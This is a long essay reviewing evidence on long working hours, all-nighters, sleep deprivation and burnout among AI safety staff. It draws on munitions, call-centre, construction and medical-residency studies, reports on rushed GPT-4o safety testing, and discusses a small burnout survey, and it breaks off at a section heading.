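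Redwood in 2023 was an extreme case. It ran Constellation, an office it shared with other safety organisations and some Open Philanthropy employees, and one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board. Someone who quit after a quarrel could expect to meet their old manager, their next employer and a possible funder in the same office. More than ten people told the critics they felt pressure at Constellation to conform or defer to others. A reader objected that every workplace exerts some pressure of this kind, and Omega agreed that the claim was hard to judge.

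Many people are happy to live this way, and some say it makes them more productive. It would be patronising to treat every 60-hour week as a sign of pressure, and an engineer who could earn more elsewhere is, in one sense, free to leave. But leaving may also mean losing their friends and their home, and they may believe it would make a catastrophe slightly more likely. They may therefore feel that they have no acceptable way to refuse extra work, even though they are able to.

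Employees can learn more about whether long hours are required from how an organisation treats a colleague who slows down than from their contracts. If someone works 40-hour weeks for two months during a divorce and keeps their job and standing, colleagues have good reason to believe that longer weeks are voluntary. If that person soon loses their job, colleagues will probably conclude that the longer hours were compulsory all along. The allegation about firings at Redwood is therefore important to the argument about hours, even though the critics presented it as a complaint about management.

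## How output changes with hours worked

Long hours only help if people get more done, and people in AI safety disagree about how much more. Oliver Habryka thinks the tenth hour of a day is often worth more than the third, while Will MacAskill doubts that the ninth and tenth add anything in the long run. The relevant studies were mostly done in factories, on building sites and in a call centre, where output is easy to count. None covered AI safety staff, so they can only suggest what longer hours would do in this field.

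### Average, marginal and total output

Total output is everything a person produces in a week. Average output is that total divided by the hours worked, and marginal output is what one more hour adds. The table gives invented figures for an engineer.

| Hours a week | Total output | Average output per hour | Output of each of the last ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
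| 60 | 52 | 0.87 | 0.4 |
| 70 | 50 | 0.71 | −0.2 |

Going from 40 hours to 60 makes this engineer 13% less productive per hour, but they still get 30% more done. Their total output starts to fall only after 60 hours. An extra hour can reduce total output if a tired engineer introduces a bug that takes two hours to find, or sleeps so little that the next morning goes slowly.

An extra hour may not be worth working even if it increases output. The ten hours between 50 and 60 add only four units, which the engineer has to weigh against time with friends and the risk of burning out.

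Shorter shifts can raise output per hour while reducing each worker's total output. *How long can people usefully work*, a research review by Lynette Bye, a coach who works with effective altruists, describes a 1920 study of a British factory that cut shifts from eight hours to six. Output per hour rose by between 4.7% and 10.6%, but each worker made about 17 to 21% less per shift. The factory could make up the difference by running more shifts with more workers. An AI safety organisation that can't find another senior researcher would lose that output.

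### Munitions workers in the First World War

The most cited measurements come from British arms factories. The government suspended its limits on working hours in 1914, and many men were soon working 70 to 90 hours a week. An official committee then asked investigators to find out whether these hours produced more shells.

One of the investigators, H. M. Vernon, recorded the hours and output of about 210 workers at a factory in the Midlands, mostly during 1916. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed Vernon's 122 weekly averages, which cover four groups of workers and working weeks of 24 to 72.5 hours. Up to about 49 hours, output was proportional to hours, so the 45th hour produced as much as the 25th. After that, each extra hour added less, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced roughly as much as a 56-hour one.

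The exact peak is uncertain. Other curves that Pencavel fitted to the same data peak at 64 or 67 hours, and few of the recorded weeks were that long. He thought it safer to conclude that output changes little as hours rise beyond 60.

Workers also produced about 10% less in weeks that included Sunday work than in weeks with the same number of hours and a day off. Pencavel estimated that six eight-hour days yielded slightly more output than seven ten-hour days, despite being 22 fewer hours of work. This is some of the best measured support for a weekly day off, which Ben Hoffman recommended for quite different reasons.

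The army's demand for shells largely determined how long people worked. This makes the data more useful, because workers who choose their own hours may stay late when they feel strong and go home when tired, which would make long hours look better than they are. But the figures leave out workers who were too ill to come in, so they probably understate the harm done by long hours. They also do not measure the quality of the pieces, and wartime patriotism may have kept tired people working.

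The pattern also varied between jobs. Among 43 women who cut heavy shell forgings, output was roughly proportional to hours from 25 to 63 hours a week, though most of the women worked less than 49. Records from the same kind of work show that hourly output rose early in a shift of ten and a half working hours and fell later, though the last hour still added to the total.

The 49-hour threshold is closer to a count of focused hours than of clocked hours, because Vernon excluded meals, interruptions, and time spent setting up and cleaning. By that measure, Buck Shlegeris's 47 hours and Niel Bowerman's 35 to 40 were both below the threshold. A week of 60 clocked hours may include fewer than 49 hours of work. The munitions data therefore don't show that such a week is counterproductive, even if thinking is as tiring as operating a lathe, though it may well be more tiring.

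### Call-centre agents

Answering customer calls is closer to office work, though still far from research. *Working Hours and Productivity* (Collewet and Sauermann, 2017) studied 332 agents at a Dutch mobile phone company's call centre between 2008 and the start of 2010. The company's planners set each agent's hours mainly from forecasts of customer demand. Agents could state preferences, but the economists found little sign that they worked longer on their better days.

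A study of call-centre agents compared each agent's long days with the same agent's short ones. When an agent worked 1% longer in a day, they answered about 0.9% more calls. If that relationship held over a wider range, doubling a shift from three hours to six would produce about 87% more calls. Agents in their first year slowed down much more than experienced ones, either because unfamiliar work is more tiring or because people who tired easily had left before becoming experienced.

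This study did measure quality, which improved slightly with longer hours. Customers were a little less likely to ring back within a week, and agents had to make fewer follow-up calls. The agents may have become more careful as they slowed down, or may have learned during the day how to solve that day's problems.

Collewet and Sauermann counted only time spent handling calls, and found that people slowed down as their hours increased. The slowdown disappeared when they counted all time at the workplace, including breaks and training. Two employers could therefore study the same staff and disagree about whether long days make people less productive, if one measures clocked hours and the other focused hours.

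The agents averaged only 17.7 hours a week on calls, so the study shows that some fatigue appears well below a full-time week, but it doesn't show what happens at 60 hours. The economists expected the effect to be much stronger for full-time staff.

They also reviewed studies in which something besides the worker's own choice changed the hours. Paramedics and workers in the Hawthorne factory experiments of the 1920s and 1930s produced less per hour as their hours rose, while citrus pickers' output stayed proportional to their hours. When new laws restricted compulsory overtime for nurses, the quality of care fell, apparently because employers changed their mix of permanent and temporary staff. An AI safety organisation that cut its hours and filled the gaps with short-term contractors might have the same problem.

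### Bye's review for effective altruists

Bye wanted to tell her clients how long they could work before extra hours stopped being useful. She guessed that the value of an extra hour falls steeply at around 40 to 50 hours a week, and that total output starts to fall between 50 and 70. But she had little confidence in these numbers because they relied on only two sets of data, including research on munitions workers that she suspected used tiny samples.

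The other study covered 1,114 chief executives, who worked 52 hours a week on average. Those who worked 10% longer ran companies that were about 3.3% more productive. Bye plotted the data herself and thought the benefit flattened out shortly after 40 hours, though she warned that she was judging one graph by eye. Chief executives largely choose their own hours, and running a growing company may take more time, so the longer hours may not have caused the higher sales. Sales are also a poor measure of the amount or quality of one person's work.

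Bye was also sceptical of the popular claim that nobody can concentrate intensely for more than about four hours a day. Cal Newport made this claim in his book *Deep Work*, relying on a 1993 paper about how experts practise. Elizabeth Van Nostrand checked that paper's sources and found that many of the studies were very small and involved monotonous tasks such as memorising digits.

The research on learning is better, but it concerns practice rather than work in general. In one study, postal workers learned to type in an average of 34.9 hours if they practised for one hour a day, and 49.7 hours if they practised for four. The second group needed almost fifteen more hours but finished in 12 days instead of 35. Quadrupling the daily hours made these workers learn almost three times as fast, which partly supports Arjun Panickssery's argument that people who work longer learn faster. A research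 fellow with three months to master a new method might reasonably accept the extra hours.

Bye ultimately trusted productive people's own reports more than the studies. These people commonly described three to five hours of deep work a day on their main priority, followed by several hours of easier work. She also knew people who consistently managed 8 to 12 focused hours a day, but most of them were chronically stressed about work. She couldn't tell whether the stress was a cause or a result of the long hours.

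An EA Forum writer who cited the review estimated that the hyperproductive people they knew worked anywhere from 30 to 50 hours a week. The writer said these people had good focus and worked on important things. A commenter replied that very productive people tend to work extremely hard, but later decided that a roughly nine-to-five week was probably best for long-term impact.

Bye encouraged readers to experiment on themselves. In her own test, she wrote for one hour a day on two days, four hours on two days and eight hours on two days, and counted her words each hour. Anyone can easily repeat this, though word counts don't show whether the paragraphs written in the eighth hour survived editing.

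Some of her readers thought looking for a single limit was misleading. One said he could spend 12 hours a day on a technically difficult hobby but couldn't imagine more than eight at work, where meetings, unclear assignments and artificial deadlines tired him. If that is common, bad management causes part of the apparent limit on working hours. This might also help explain why chief executives, who control their own conditions, tolerate long weeks.

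### Whether long weeks backfire after twelve weeks

In the 2025 LessWrong thread about *Consider chilling out in 2028*, the reader who favoured holidays claimed that people get "dumb fast after hour 40" and that long hours backfire after about twelve weeks. The munitions data contradict the first claim, at least for manual work, because output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 a week. The second claim resembles a much older one about construction.

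The Business Roundtable's *Scheduled Overtime Effect on Construction Projects* (1980) converts the long weeks that employers scheduled for their crews into the number of normal hours each week was worth. The Roundtable represents large American companies, which pay for a lot of construction, and its report criticised overtime for inflating costs.

| Weeks since the long hours began | Output of a 50-hour week, in normal hours | Output of a 60-hour week, in normal hours |
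|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 46.3 | 54.0 |
| 3–4 | 45.0 | 51.6 |
| 5–6 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| 7–8 | 40.0 | 42.6 |
| 9–10 | 37.6 | 39.6 |

After about two months, a crew working 60-hour weeks got no more done each week than it would have in 40 hours. Productivity was lowest after nine to twelve weeks, which may be where the twelve-week claim comes from.

The report also concluded that a project on 60-hour weeks for more than about two months would finish later than one on 40-hour weeks. Its own figures don't support this. Over the first ten weeks, the 60-hour crew does the equivalent of about 472 normal hours of work, while the 40-hour crew does 400. If the 60-hour crew's output then fell 0.4 hours a week short of the 40-hour crew's, its 72-hour lead would last more than three years. A 50-hour crew would lose its smaller lead after about twenty weeks. The crews would be exhausted and expensive long before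 they lost their leads, but those problems are separate from whether the project finishes late.

Video game studios call long periods of overtime before a release "crunch", and people arguing about it often say it stops helping after about two months. In *Research and the Realities of Time Worked*, Dodds quotes Evan Robinson's popular 2005 essay *Why Crunch Mode Doesn't Work*. Robinson argued that at 60 hours a week, lost productivity outweighs the extra hours within a couple of months. He also claimed that working five eight-hour days a week maximises long-term output in every industry researchers had studied over the past century.

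The economist Robin Hanson challenged this second claim in *Construction Peaks At 60Hr/Wk*. The newest study behind the version he read was from 1980 and covered construction, so developers who repeat the two-month limit may be relying on data about construction workers. Crunch could be worse than overtime on a building site, because a tired programmer can do damage that stays hidden for months, but construction data can't show that.

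Hanson also found later papers in which total output on construction projects peaked at 60 hours a week. One of them, *Impact of Extended Overtime on Construction Labor Productivity* (Hanna, Taylor and Sullivan, 2005), used questionnaire data on 88 American projects, many of which lasted more than fifteen weeks, according to Hanson. It found that output per hour fell as weekly hours rose and as projects went on. This is compatible with Hanson's point, because total output can keep rising while output per hour falls.

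*Scheduled Overtime and Labor Productivity* analysed four industrial projects and found that efficiency fell by 10 to 15% in 50- and 60-hour weeks. At that rate, a 60-hour week still produces as much as 51 to 54 normal hours. The analysis tracked rework as one of the disruptions, so it at least partly accounts for quality.

Tiredness may not be the main cause of the losses. *Effects of Scheduled Overtime on Labor Productivity* (1994), a report for the construction industry, attributed them to the growing difficulty of supplying crews with what they needed. When crews use up materials faster than they arrive, they spend some of their overtime waiting. A researcher who stays until ten at night may similarly be waiting for computing time, or for an answer from a manager who has gone home.

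One finding from this literature does support taking more holidays. *Effects of Scheduled Overtime on Labor Productivity* (1990), an earlier review for the same industry, reported that engineering work seemed to reach the point of no return three to four times sooner than construction. If construction crews reach it after eight weeks, engineers would reach it after two or three. However, the review called its calculation a mathematical exercise, only as accurate as the efficiency curves behind it.

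There is also some evidence that fatigue carries over from one week to the next. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, tested whether a long week leaves people too little time to recover. Collewet and Sauermann report that he found munitions workers produced less in the weeks after a long one. In their own call centre study, the hours agents had worked on previous days made no difference to their output, but those agents rarely worked long hours.

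So fatigue probably builds up over several weeks, particularly when employers impose the hours. The studies don't support twelve weeks as a general limit, and it remains doubtful that people who go past twelve weeks produce less than they would in a 40-hour week. Another participant in the thread linked to Bye's review and called the evidence a "weakly held prior easily overturned by personal experience". That seems about right, but people who never measure their output may struggle to tell from experience whether their 65th hour of the week is useful.

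### Research, operations and engineering

Andy Matuschak, a software designer and independent researcher, writes in *It's hard to do difficult creative work for more than a few hours* that he can usually manage three hours of such work a day, and at most four or five. If he pushes on past this limit, he becomes detached and cares less about the work, sometimes with lasting effects. With programming and other more mechanical work, his returns diminish only after eight or nine hours. This is one person's experience, but it closely matches what Bye heard from productive people and what Paul Graham said about writing.

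Suppose a researcher can work well on hard problems for four hours a day. Over five days that makes 20 hours, whether each working day lasts eight hours or twelve. The researcher can use the extra time in a longer day to run experiments, answer email and comment on drafts, but staying late may not help solve the central problem sooner.

If the limit resets each night, a sixth day would add four good hours, but longer hours on the other five days would not. The call-centre data weakly support this, since spreading the same hours over more days seemed slightly better for output, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The munitions data suggest working no more than six days a week.

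Operations work is more like making shells, since much of it consists of separate, countable tasks. A visa application filed in the 48th hour of the week helps as much as one filed in the eighth, provided it has no mistakes. An events or finance team's output plausibly stays roughly proportional to focused hours up to the high forties a week. Engineering probably falls in between, because building a known set of tests is fairly mechanical but deciding how to structure the software is not.

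The choice of problem can outweigh all these differences, as Spencer Greenberg's equation implies. Bye expected this choice to matter much more than total hours if some tasks are ten or more times as important as others. At a ratio of ten, 60 fully productive hours on the lesser project are worth 15% of a normal 40-hour week on the better one. None of the output studies could detect such a loss, or show whether long hours had crowded out the thinking that Raymond Arnold wanted to protect.

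Competition makes extra hours more valuable. In the Business Roundtable's figures, four 60-hour weeks produce about 211 normal hours of work, compared with 160 from four 40-hour weeks, so a month of long hours can finish a project more than a week sooner. For a safety team testing a model before a company releases it, that week may decide whether the results affect the release. The EA Forum writer with the hyperproductive acquaintances accepted that speed clearly matters in political campaigns and in start-ups with less than a year's money left. Finishing sooner matters much less for a paper that will be equally useful in March or April, and its author still has to recover from the long hours.

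AI agents that run overnight could change how valuable late hours are. An engineer who spends the last half-hour of the day giving an agent clear instructions may have eight hours of its work to look at in the morning. That half-hour is unusually valuable, and staying until midnight to watch the agent adds much less. Someone also has to check the work, and employees at AI companies have already complained to the BBC about how much they have to review. If careful checking becomes the main limit on what a team produces, the value of an hour will depend more on how alert the person is. Late hours might still be valuable on a team whose agents often get stuck, since someone awake at two in the morning can restart a run that would otherwise lose the whole night.

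## What a night without sleep does to technical work and judgement

Someone who gets up at two in the morning to restart a stalled run may have to check its results at nine. The studies of output don't help much to predict how well the check will go, because they mostly cover long days and weeks in which people presumably still slept. Sleep researchers have kept volunteers awake in laboratories, and hospitals have compared shift patterns for junior doctors, but nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI safety staff. Public knowledge of safety teams working through the night comes mainly from journalists' interviews.

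### One night awake

A missed night harms some abilities far more than others. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) pooled 70 articles about healthy adults who had gone without sleep for up to 48 hours. The studies had about 1,500 participants in total. The table gives the average losses in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores normally vary.

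| Kind of task | Example | Loss of accuracy | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | pressing a button when a signal appears | 0.76 (missed signals) | 0.73 |
| Working memory | holding a few items in mind, then answering a question about them | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Complex attention | responding to some signals and ignoring others | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Short-term memory | recalling a list of words | 0.38 | not analysed |
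| Processing speed | doing sums one after another | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | solving logic puzzles | 0.13 | not analysed |

A loss of 0.76 means that the average person who has missed a night's sleep does worse than roughly 78% of rested people. The figure for reasoning is about 55%. The losses in reasoning and in accuracy on the processing-speed tests were both small enough to be due to chance.

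The finding on reasoning offers limited reassurance to people who reason for a living, because it rests on only 12 results. These ranged from a slight improvement to a fall of more than one standard deviation. Some of the tests also drew on long-held knowledge, which people tend to retain when tired.

Technical work also involves more than reasoning. An engineer looking for a bug has to keep several values in mind and read through long logs in which almost every line is normal. Lim and Dinges discuss a theory that sleep loss harms performance most on dull tasks because nothing in them holds a tired person's attention. Reading logs is usually duller than solving puzzles. Someone who has been up all night may follow a colleague's proof well enough but miss that two columns in the results file are mislabelled.

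Nobody can rely on tired people to stay accurate by slowing down and taking more care. Accuracy and speed fell by similar amounts within each kind of task, and accuracy got worse the longer people had been awake.

Newer studies mostly agree about attention but are less clear about other mental abilities. *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation on inhibitory control* (Choong, Byrne and colleagues, 2024) combined 24 studies of whether people can hold back a response they are primed to make. In one test, participants press a button for most letters but must not press it for X. Across the studies, sleep loss worsened performance by almost half a standard deviation. Most of the studies did not assign people at random, and several found no effect.

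Getting some sleep appears to protect the more complex mental abilities, at least for one night. *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function*, by Wüst and her colleagues, analysed 44 studies in which people slept for about four hours instead of eight. Their attention wandered more and they reacted more slowly, but their working memory and self-control did not get significantly worse. Fewer studies had tested those two abilities, so further research may show that they suffer too. Even so, an engineer who could sleep from three until seven should probably do that rather than stay up all night.

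### Two weeks of short nights

Many people who never work through the night still sleep too little for weeks before a deadline. In a 2003 study of this kind of sleep loss, Hans Van Dongen, David Dinges and colleagues kept healthy young adults in a laboratory for nearly three weeks. For 14 nights they allowed 13 people four hours in bed, 13 people six hours and nine people eight hours. Every two hours during the day, participants took a ten-minute attention test, in which any reaction slower than half a second counted as a lapse.

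People who spent eight hours in bed stayed roughly stable, while those who spent six or four got steadily worse. *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction* (Banks and Dinges, 2007) reports that by the seventh day, the six-hour group had about 54 lapses over the day's nine tests and the four-hour group had about 70. After two weeks, the six-hour group was as impaired on this test as people who had missed one whole night of sleep, and the four-hour group as people who had missed two. Popular accounts often apply the two-night figure to six hours of sleep, because the paper's abstract combines the two groups.

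The participants' ratings of their sleepiness rose in the first days and then levelled off while their performance kept falling, and at the end they said they felt only slightly sleepy. The six-hour and four-hour groups gave similar ratings, although the four-hour group was performing clearly worse. People generally know they are tired after an all-nighter and may ask a colleague to check their work, but someone who has slept five and a half hours a night for a fortnight may see no reason to.

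The groups were small, and the participants had no caffeine and no real work to do. A study from a second laboratory, *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), found a somewhat different pattern. Gregory Belenky and colleagues gave 66 people three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. Reactions in the five- and seven-hour groups slowed, then seemed to level off at the slower speed. Three nights of eight hours did not fully restore them, so a free weekend after a long push may not be enough.

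Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that some people are consistently much more vulnerable to sleep loss than others, as if vulnerability were a trait. A founder who claims to cope well on five hours' sleep may be right, but that doesn't show what the rest of the team can manage. The founder may also be wrong, because people judge their own impairment poorly.

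### The argument over sleeping less

Alexey Guzey, a writer known for a detailed attack on the bestseller *Why We Sleep*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In a 2022 essay that many readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum admired, he reported cutting his sleep from about 7.5 hours a night to just under six. By his count, this gave him 33 extra days of waking life a year. An extra hour and a half a day adds up to more than ten hours a week, enough to go from a 50-hour work week to a 60-hour one without giving up any free time.

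Guzey compared modern beds to junk food, which people eat too much of because it is so pleasant. He pointed to a study of 84 hunter-gatherers, who slept 6.5 hours on average. Fasting and exercise are stressful in the short run but healthy, and he thought an occasional night of very little sleep might be too. He also distrusted sleep science as a field. Most of its experiments are small, few researchers publish their analysis plans in advance, and in his view their funding depends on sleep being important. When he slept four hours a night for about two weeks and tested himself, he found no decline in his thinking.

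Natália Mendonça replied on LessWrong a few weeks later. She pointed out that Guzey used sleep research when it suited him, for instance against *Why We Sleep*, and dismissed it otherwise. She wrote that the argument from fasting would work just as well for stubbing one's toe, which is also a short-term stress. She cited several meta-analyses in which short sleep impaired attention and other abilities, and others in which it reduced the body's response to insulin. One reader added that the hunter-gatherers had spent eight or nine hours in bed.

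Mendonça has the stronger argument about severe sleep loss, but the experiments she cited do not settle what happens to someone who sleeps an hour less than usual. A commenter who checked the largest meta-analysis on thinking found that participants had typically slept a little over four hours. Mendonça herself did not think moderately short sleep had been shown to shorten lives. Van Dongen's six-hour group was closer to Guzey's schedule, and its performance did get worse, but those participants spent six hours in bed and so slept less than that, and Guzey also took naps.

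His test on himself is weak evidence because he had no comparison group, and practice on the tests could have hidden a decline. Another reader cut their sleep to about six and a half hours after reading him, felt good and still recommended it three years later. But early on, this reader also noticed small slips of working memory, perhaps one every day or two. The extra time may be worth those slips to someone writing essays, but it is less worthwhile for an engineer whose slip could delete the only copy of a test run.

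The most serious part of Mendonça's reply was about mania, a state of abnormally high energy in which people need little sleep and often make reckless decisions. A single night without sleep can trigger it in a substantial share of people with bipolar disorder, even if they are depressed at the time. Fewer than half of people hospitalised with a manic episode have returned to their previous work and living situation two years later. Guzey did not dispute the danger. He had noted that missing a night's sleep quickly relieves depression in about half of patients, but had warned readers with bipolar disorder, in capital letters, not to try it.

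Some people with bipolar disorder don't yet know they have it, and others have good reasons not to tell their manager. An employer who expects occasional all-nighters can't be sure they are safe for everyone, so it should let people refuse without explaining why. Someone in the early stages of mania can feel wonderful and get a lot done on three hours of sleep. In an office where people admire long hours, colleagues may mistake this for dedication and not realise that the person needs to be sent home.

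### Doctors on long shifts

Doctors in training work through the night, and their mistakes can kill people, which makes them the closest large group to engineers handling an emergency. But they are a poor guide to the effects of sleep loss alone, because after 24 hours on a ward they are also worn out by the work itself, and many have napped. For this reason, *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, a pair of meta-analyses on learning, excluded studies of hospital residents.

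In 2004 Christopher Landrigan and colleagues published a trial run in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. First-year doctors worked either a traditional schedule, with regular shifts of 24 hours or more, or one without such shifts. Observers followed them and recorded their errors. Doctors on the traditional schedule made 36% more serious errors, and more than five times as many serious diagnostic errors. Diagnosis takes reasoning, which held up well in the laboratory tests, but it also requires a doctor to notice the odd blood result.

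The new schedule gave the doctors more sleep, but it also divided the work among four of them instead of three, and each worked about 65 hours a week instead of 85. Some of the improvement may have come from having an extra person.

Two much larger American trials then found no evidence that long shifts harmed patients. FIRST (2016) randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes to standard shift limits or to flexible rules that allowed longer shifts. The rate of death or serious complications was 9.0% under the standard limits and 9.1% under the flexible rules. In iCOMPARE (2019), which covered 63 internal medicine programmes, death rates under flexible rules were also no worse, within a small margin the researchers had set beforehand.

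These trials compared sets of rules more than they compared tired doctors with rested ones. Both groups had an 80-hour weekly limit, and first-year doctors in iCOMPARE slept about 6.9 hours a day under the flexible rules and 7.0 under the standard ones. Death rates also miss many errors, because nurses and senior doctors catch them before they harm anyone. A small AI safety team often has nobody to do that checking.

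One advantage of long shifts is that patients change hands less often. In the FIRST trial, 7% of surgeons in training under flexible rules said they had recently had to leave during an operation, compared with 13% under the standard limits. A doctor who takes over at midnight may not know that a patient reacted badly to a drug at six. Hospitals can reduce this risk without long shifts. After nine hospitals taught staff a standard way to hand over patients, medical errors fell by 23%, though the study compared periods before and after the change and was not randomised.

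Landrigan's later trial in six children's intensive care units, ROSTERS (2020), had the opposite result. Doctors made about 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days when they worked shifts of 16 hours or less, and 79 when they worked 24 hours or more. But doctors on the shorter shifts looked after more patients, 8.8 on average compared with 6.7, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the disadvantage of shorter shifts disappeared. Results also varied a lot between hospitals.

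The adjustment cannot prove that workload caused the errors, but it fits the earlier trial, in which the hospital added a doctor and errors fell. A safety team that bans night work and leaves the same number of tests to fewer people on each shift could easily make more mistakes than before. If three engineers are handling a serious incident, two might sleep while the third keeps watch, as long as one person can handle the incoming work. They also need ten minutes at each shift change to write down what they have ruled out and which systems they have changed, because the rested engineer may otherwise spend the first hour undoing the tired one's repair.

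### Safety tests in a hurry

The best-known account of safety staff losing sleep comes from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that the company had squeezed new tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. Some employees said the company had sent launch party invitations before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers had been given nine days for more thorough testing than originally planned. According to its sources, executives wanted to launch before Google's annual conference, and safety staff worked 20-hour days with no time to double-check their results.

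OpenAI told the Post that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team agreed that the tests had been sufficient, but said the company was rethinking its approach.

Nobody has published time logs, and people often overstate their longest weeks. If the 20-hour figure is right, though, the testers had at most four hours a night for sleep, meals and the journey home. They would have been worse off than Van Dongen's four-hour group, who were badly impaired after a week. Nine 20-hour days make 180 hours, the same as 18 ten-hour days, so on paper the testers' lost sleep brought the launch forward by nine days.

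The Journal's sources said that a later analysis found GPT-4o had exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's beliefs. The safety report that OpenAI published in August rated this risk as medium, and the company's rules allowed a release at that level. Even if better-rested testers had found the problem earlier, the launch might therefore still have gone ahead. Nor can anyone tell whether tiredness played a part, because the first results were based on incomplete data, and a team that slept well over the same nine days would have had even less time to collect more data.

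Testing periods seem to have become shorter still. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR also wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model that spring in a relatively short time.

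A short testing period does not necessarily mean that people work through the night, and the Financial Times did not report that they had. Automated tests can run while everyone sleeps. But someone still has to decide whether a strange result shows a dangerous ability or a broken test, and that decision is much harder to speed up. If a problem takes testers until the second month to find, staying up late will not let them find it in the first week.

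### What the extra hours gain and lose

Whether an all-nighter is worth it depends heavily on the task and on the consequences of a tired person's mistakes. A researcher might need eight more hours to finish a paper by noon tomorrow. Working through the night provides them, but if the researcher then gets two useful hours out of the following day instead of eight, the net gain is only two hours. The main benefit is that the eight hours come before the deadline. If missing it means waiting months for the next conference, that may well be worth a bad day, as a late night before one of Lightcone's events can be.

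The researcher can also choose what to do at three in the morning. Writing up an argument they already understand is fairly safe, because a clumsy paragraph is easy to see and fix. Copying forty numbers from a results file into a table is riskier, because the task is dull and a wrong digit is hard to spot. It makes sense to copy the numbers before dinner or leave them to a co-author who has slept. Most journals and conferences also let people correct a paper later, which limits the harm.

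Checking a safety result is a much worse task to do after a sleepless night. Suppose a tester has to read 1,000 records of a model's behaviour, and ten of them contain signs that it deceived its user. This resembles simple attention tests, in which people wait for a rare signal and miss it more often when tired. A tester who misses all ten records will write the same report as one who tested a harmless model. The report will not show the mistake, and colleagues may rely on it for months.

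The team can still use the night to run the tests, and a rested person can read the records in the morning. An AI system could sort the records first, although someone would have to check a sample of those it marked as harmless. If there is time for only half the reading, it is better for the tester to read 500 records while alert and report that number than to read all 1,000 while exhausted. Whoever decides on the release then knows how many records remain unchecked.

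That decision takes a few hours at most, and tiredness affects it in ways that are harder to predict. Lim and Dinges left decision-making out of their analysis because the studies measured such different things. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) still found the evidence complex and inconsistent. Some results are worrying, however. *The impact of sleep loss on decision making* (2025) reanalysed older data and found that people who had lost sleep responded less to how much each option was worth and chose more erratically. Safety+Health's *Pulling an all-nighter can lead to unsafe decisions* describes an experiment with 56 adults in which participants who had been awake for 24 hours felt less bad about losses.

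None of these people were deciding whether to release an AI model, and companies usually make that decision in a group. But if the whole group has been up all night, every member's judgement is likely to be weakened in the same way. After a week of preparing for a launch, they will also badly want it to be over, and a dulled reaction to possible losses would push them further towards release.

Deciding at night gains very little, since moving the meeting from midnight to ten in the morning delays the release by only ten hours. Even a nap may help. Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026) found in *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* that a short sleep undid some of the damage. Waiting matters most when the company can't reverse the decision, as when it publishes a model's weights and anyone can keep a copy.

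In an emergency, for example when someone is using a model to attack a hospital's computers, the engineer on duty can't wait until morning to act. But they can usually choose a step that others can reverse, such as switching off access, and leave the decision to restore it to colleagues who have slept.

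## How common burnout is among AI safety staff, and why

Nobody has properly measured how common burnout is among AI safety staff. The available figures come from small surveys of people who chose to take part, most of whom knew beforehand that the questions would be about mental health. An organisation that asks for long weeks should want to know how many of its staff are likely to burn out, because a rested colleague can cover for an exhausted engineer for one night, but not for the months that recovery from burnout may take.

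### The 2026 survey

Spencer Greenberg's team at Clearer Thinking ran the most detailed recent survey, and he presented the results in his interview with 80,000 Hours. It covered people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes popular among effective altruists. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. The number varied because some questions were optional and some people gave up partway through. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

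Participants chose the psychological problems they faced from a list, and the median person chose six. The most common was trouble switching off from work (68%), followed by impostor syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for one's position (60%), and burnout (59%). Guilt and anxiety each affected more than half. One participant said that because the world's needs are effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough".

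Among respondents, 52% said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder. Greenberg concluded that most people in this work find it psychologically hard but don't become clinically ill.

The survey was better at detecting harm than benefit. It included a question about how difficult the work had been for people's mental health, and a couple of participants complained that they couldn't answer that the work had helped. They said hopelessness had been one of their biggest problems, and working on the risks had largely cured it. Others said their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the risks.

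### From 80 volunteers to a whole field

Clearer Thinking advertised the survey on the EA Forum as a study of "psychological challenges", so people who had such challenges had more reason to take part. If people with burnout were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, 59% among respondents would mean a true rate of about 42%, and if they were three times as likely, about 32%. The invitation was also open to people who had left this kind of work, but those who left from exhaustion may no longer read the forum, and missing them would make the figure too low.

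The sample is also small, at approximately 80 people (Rodriguez, 2026). Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

The published results do not separate AI safety from the other causes, which included climate change, global health and factory farming. Suppose that 40 of the 80 respondents worked on AI safety. About 47 of the 80 reported burnout, so the number in AI safety could be anywhere from seven to all 40. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but anyone who quotes 59% as the rate for AI safety staff is assuming that they burn out about as often as people working on the other causes.

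The survey also does not define burnout. Greenberg said the word can mean different things, from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function. He described the 59% as having had "some experience with burnout", a much looser standard than the World Health Organization's definition.

### An estimate of lost output

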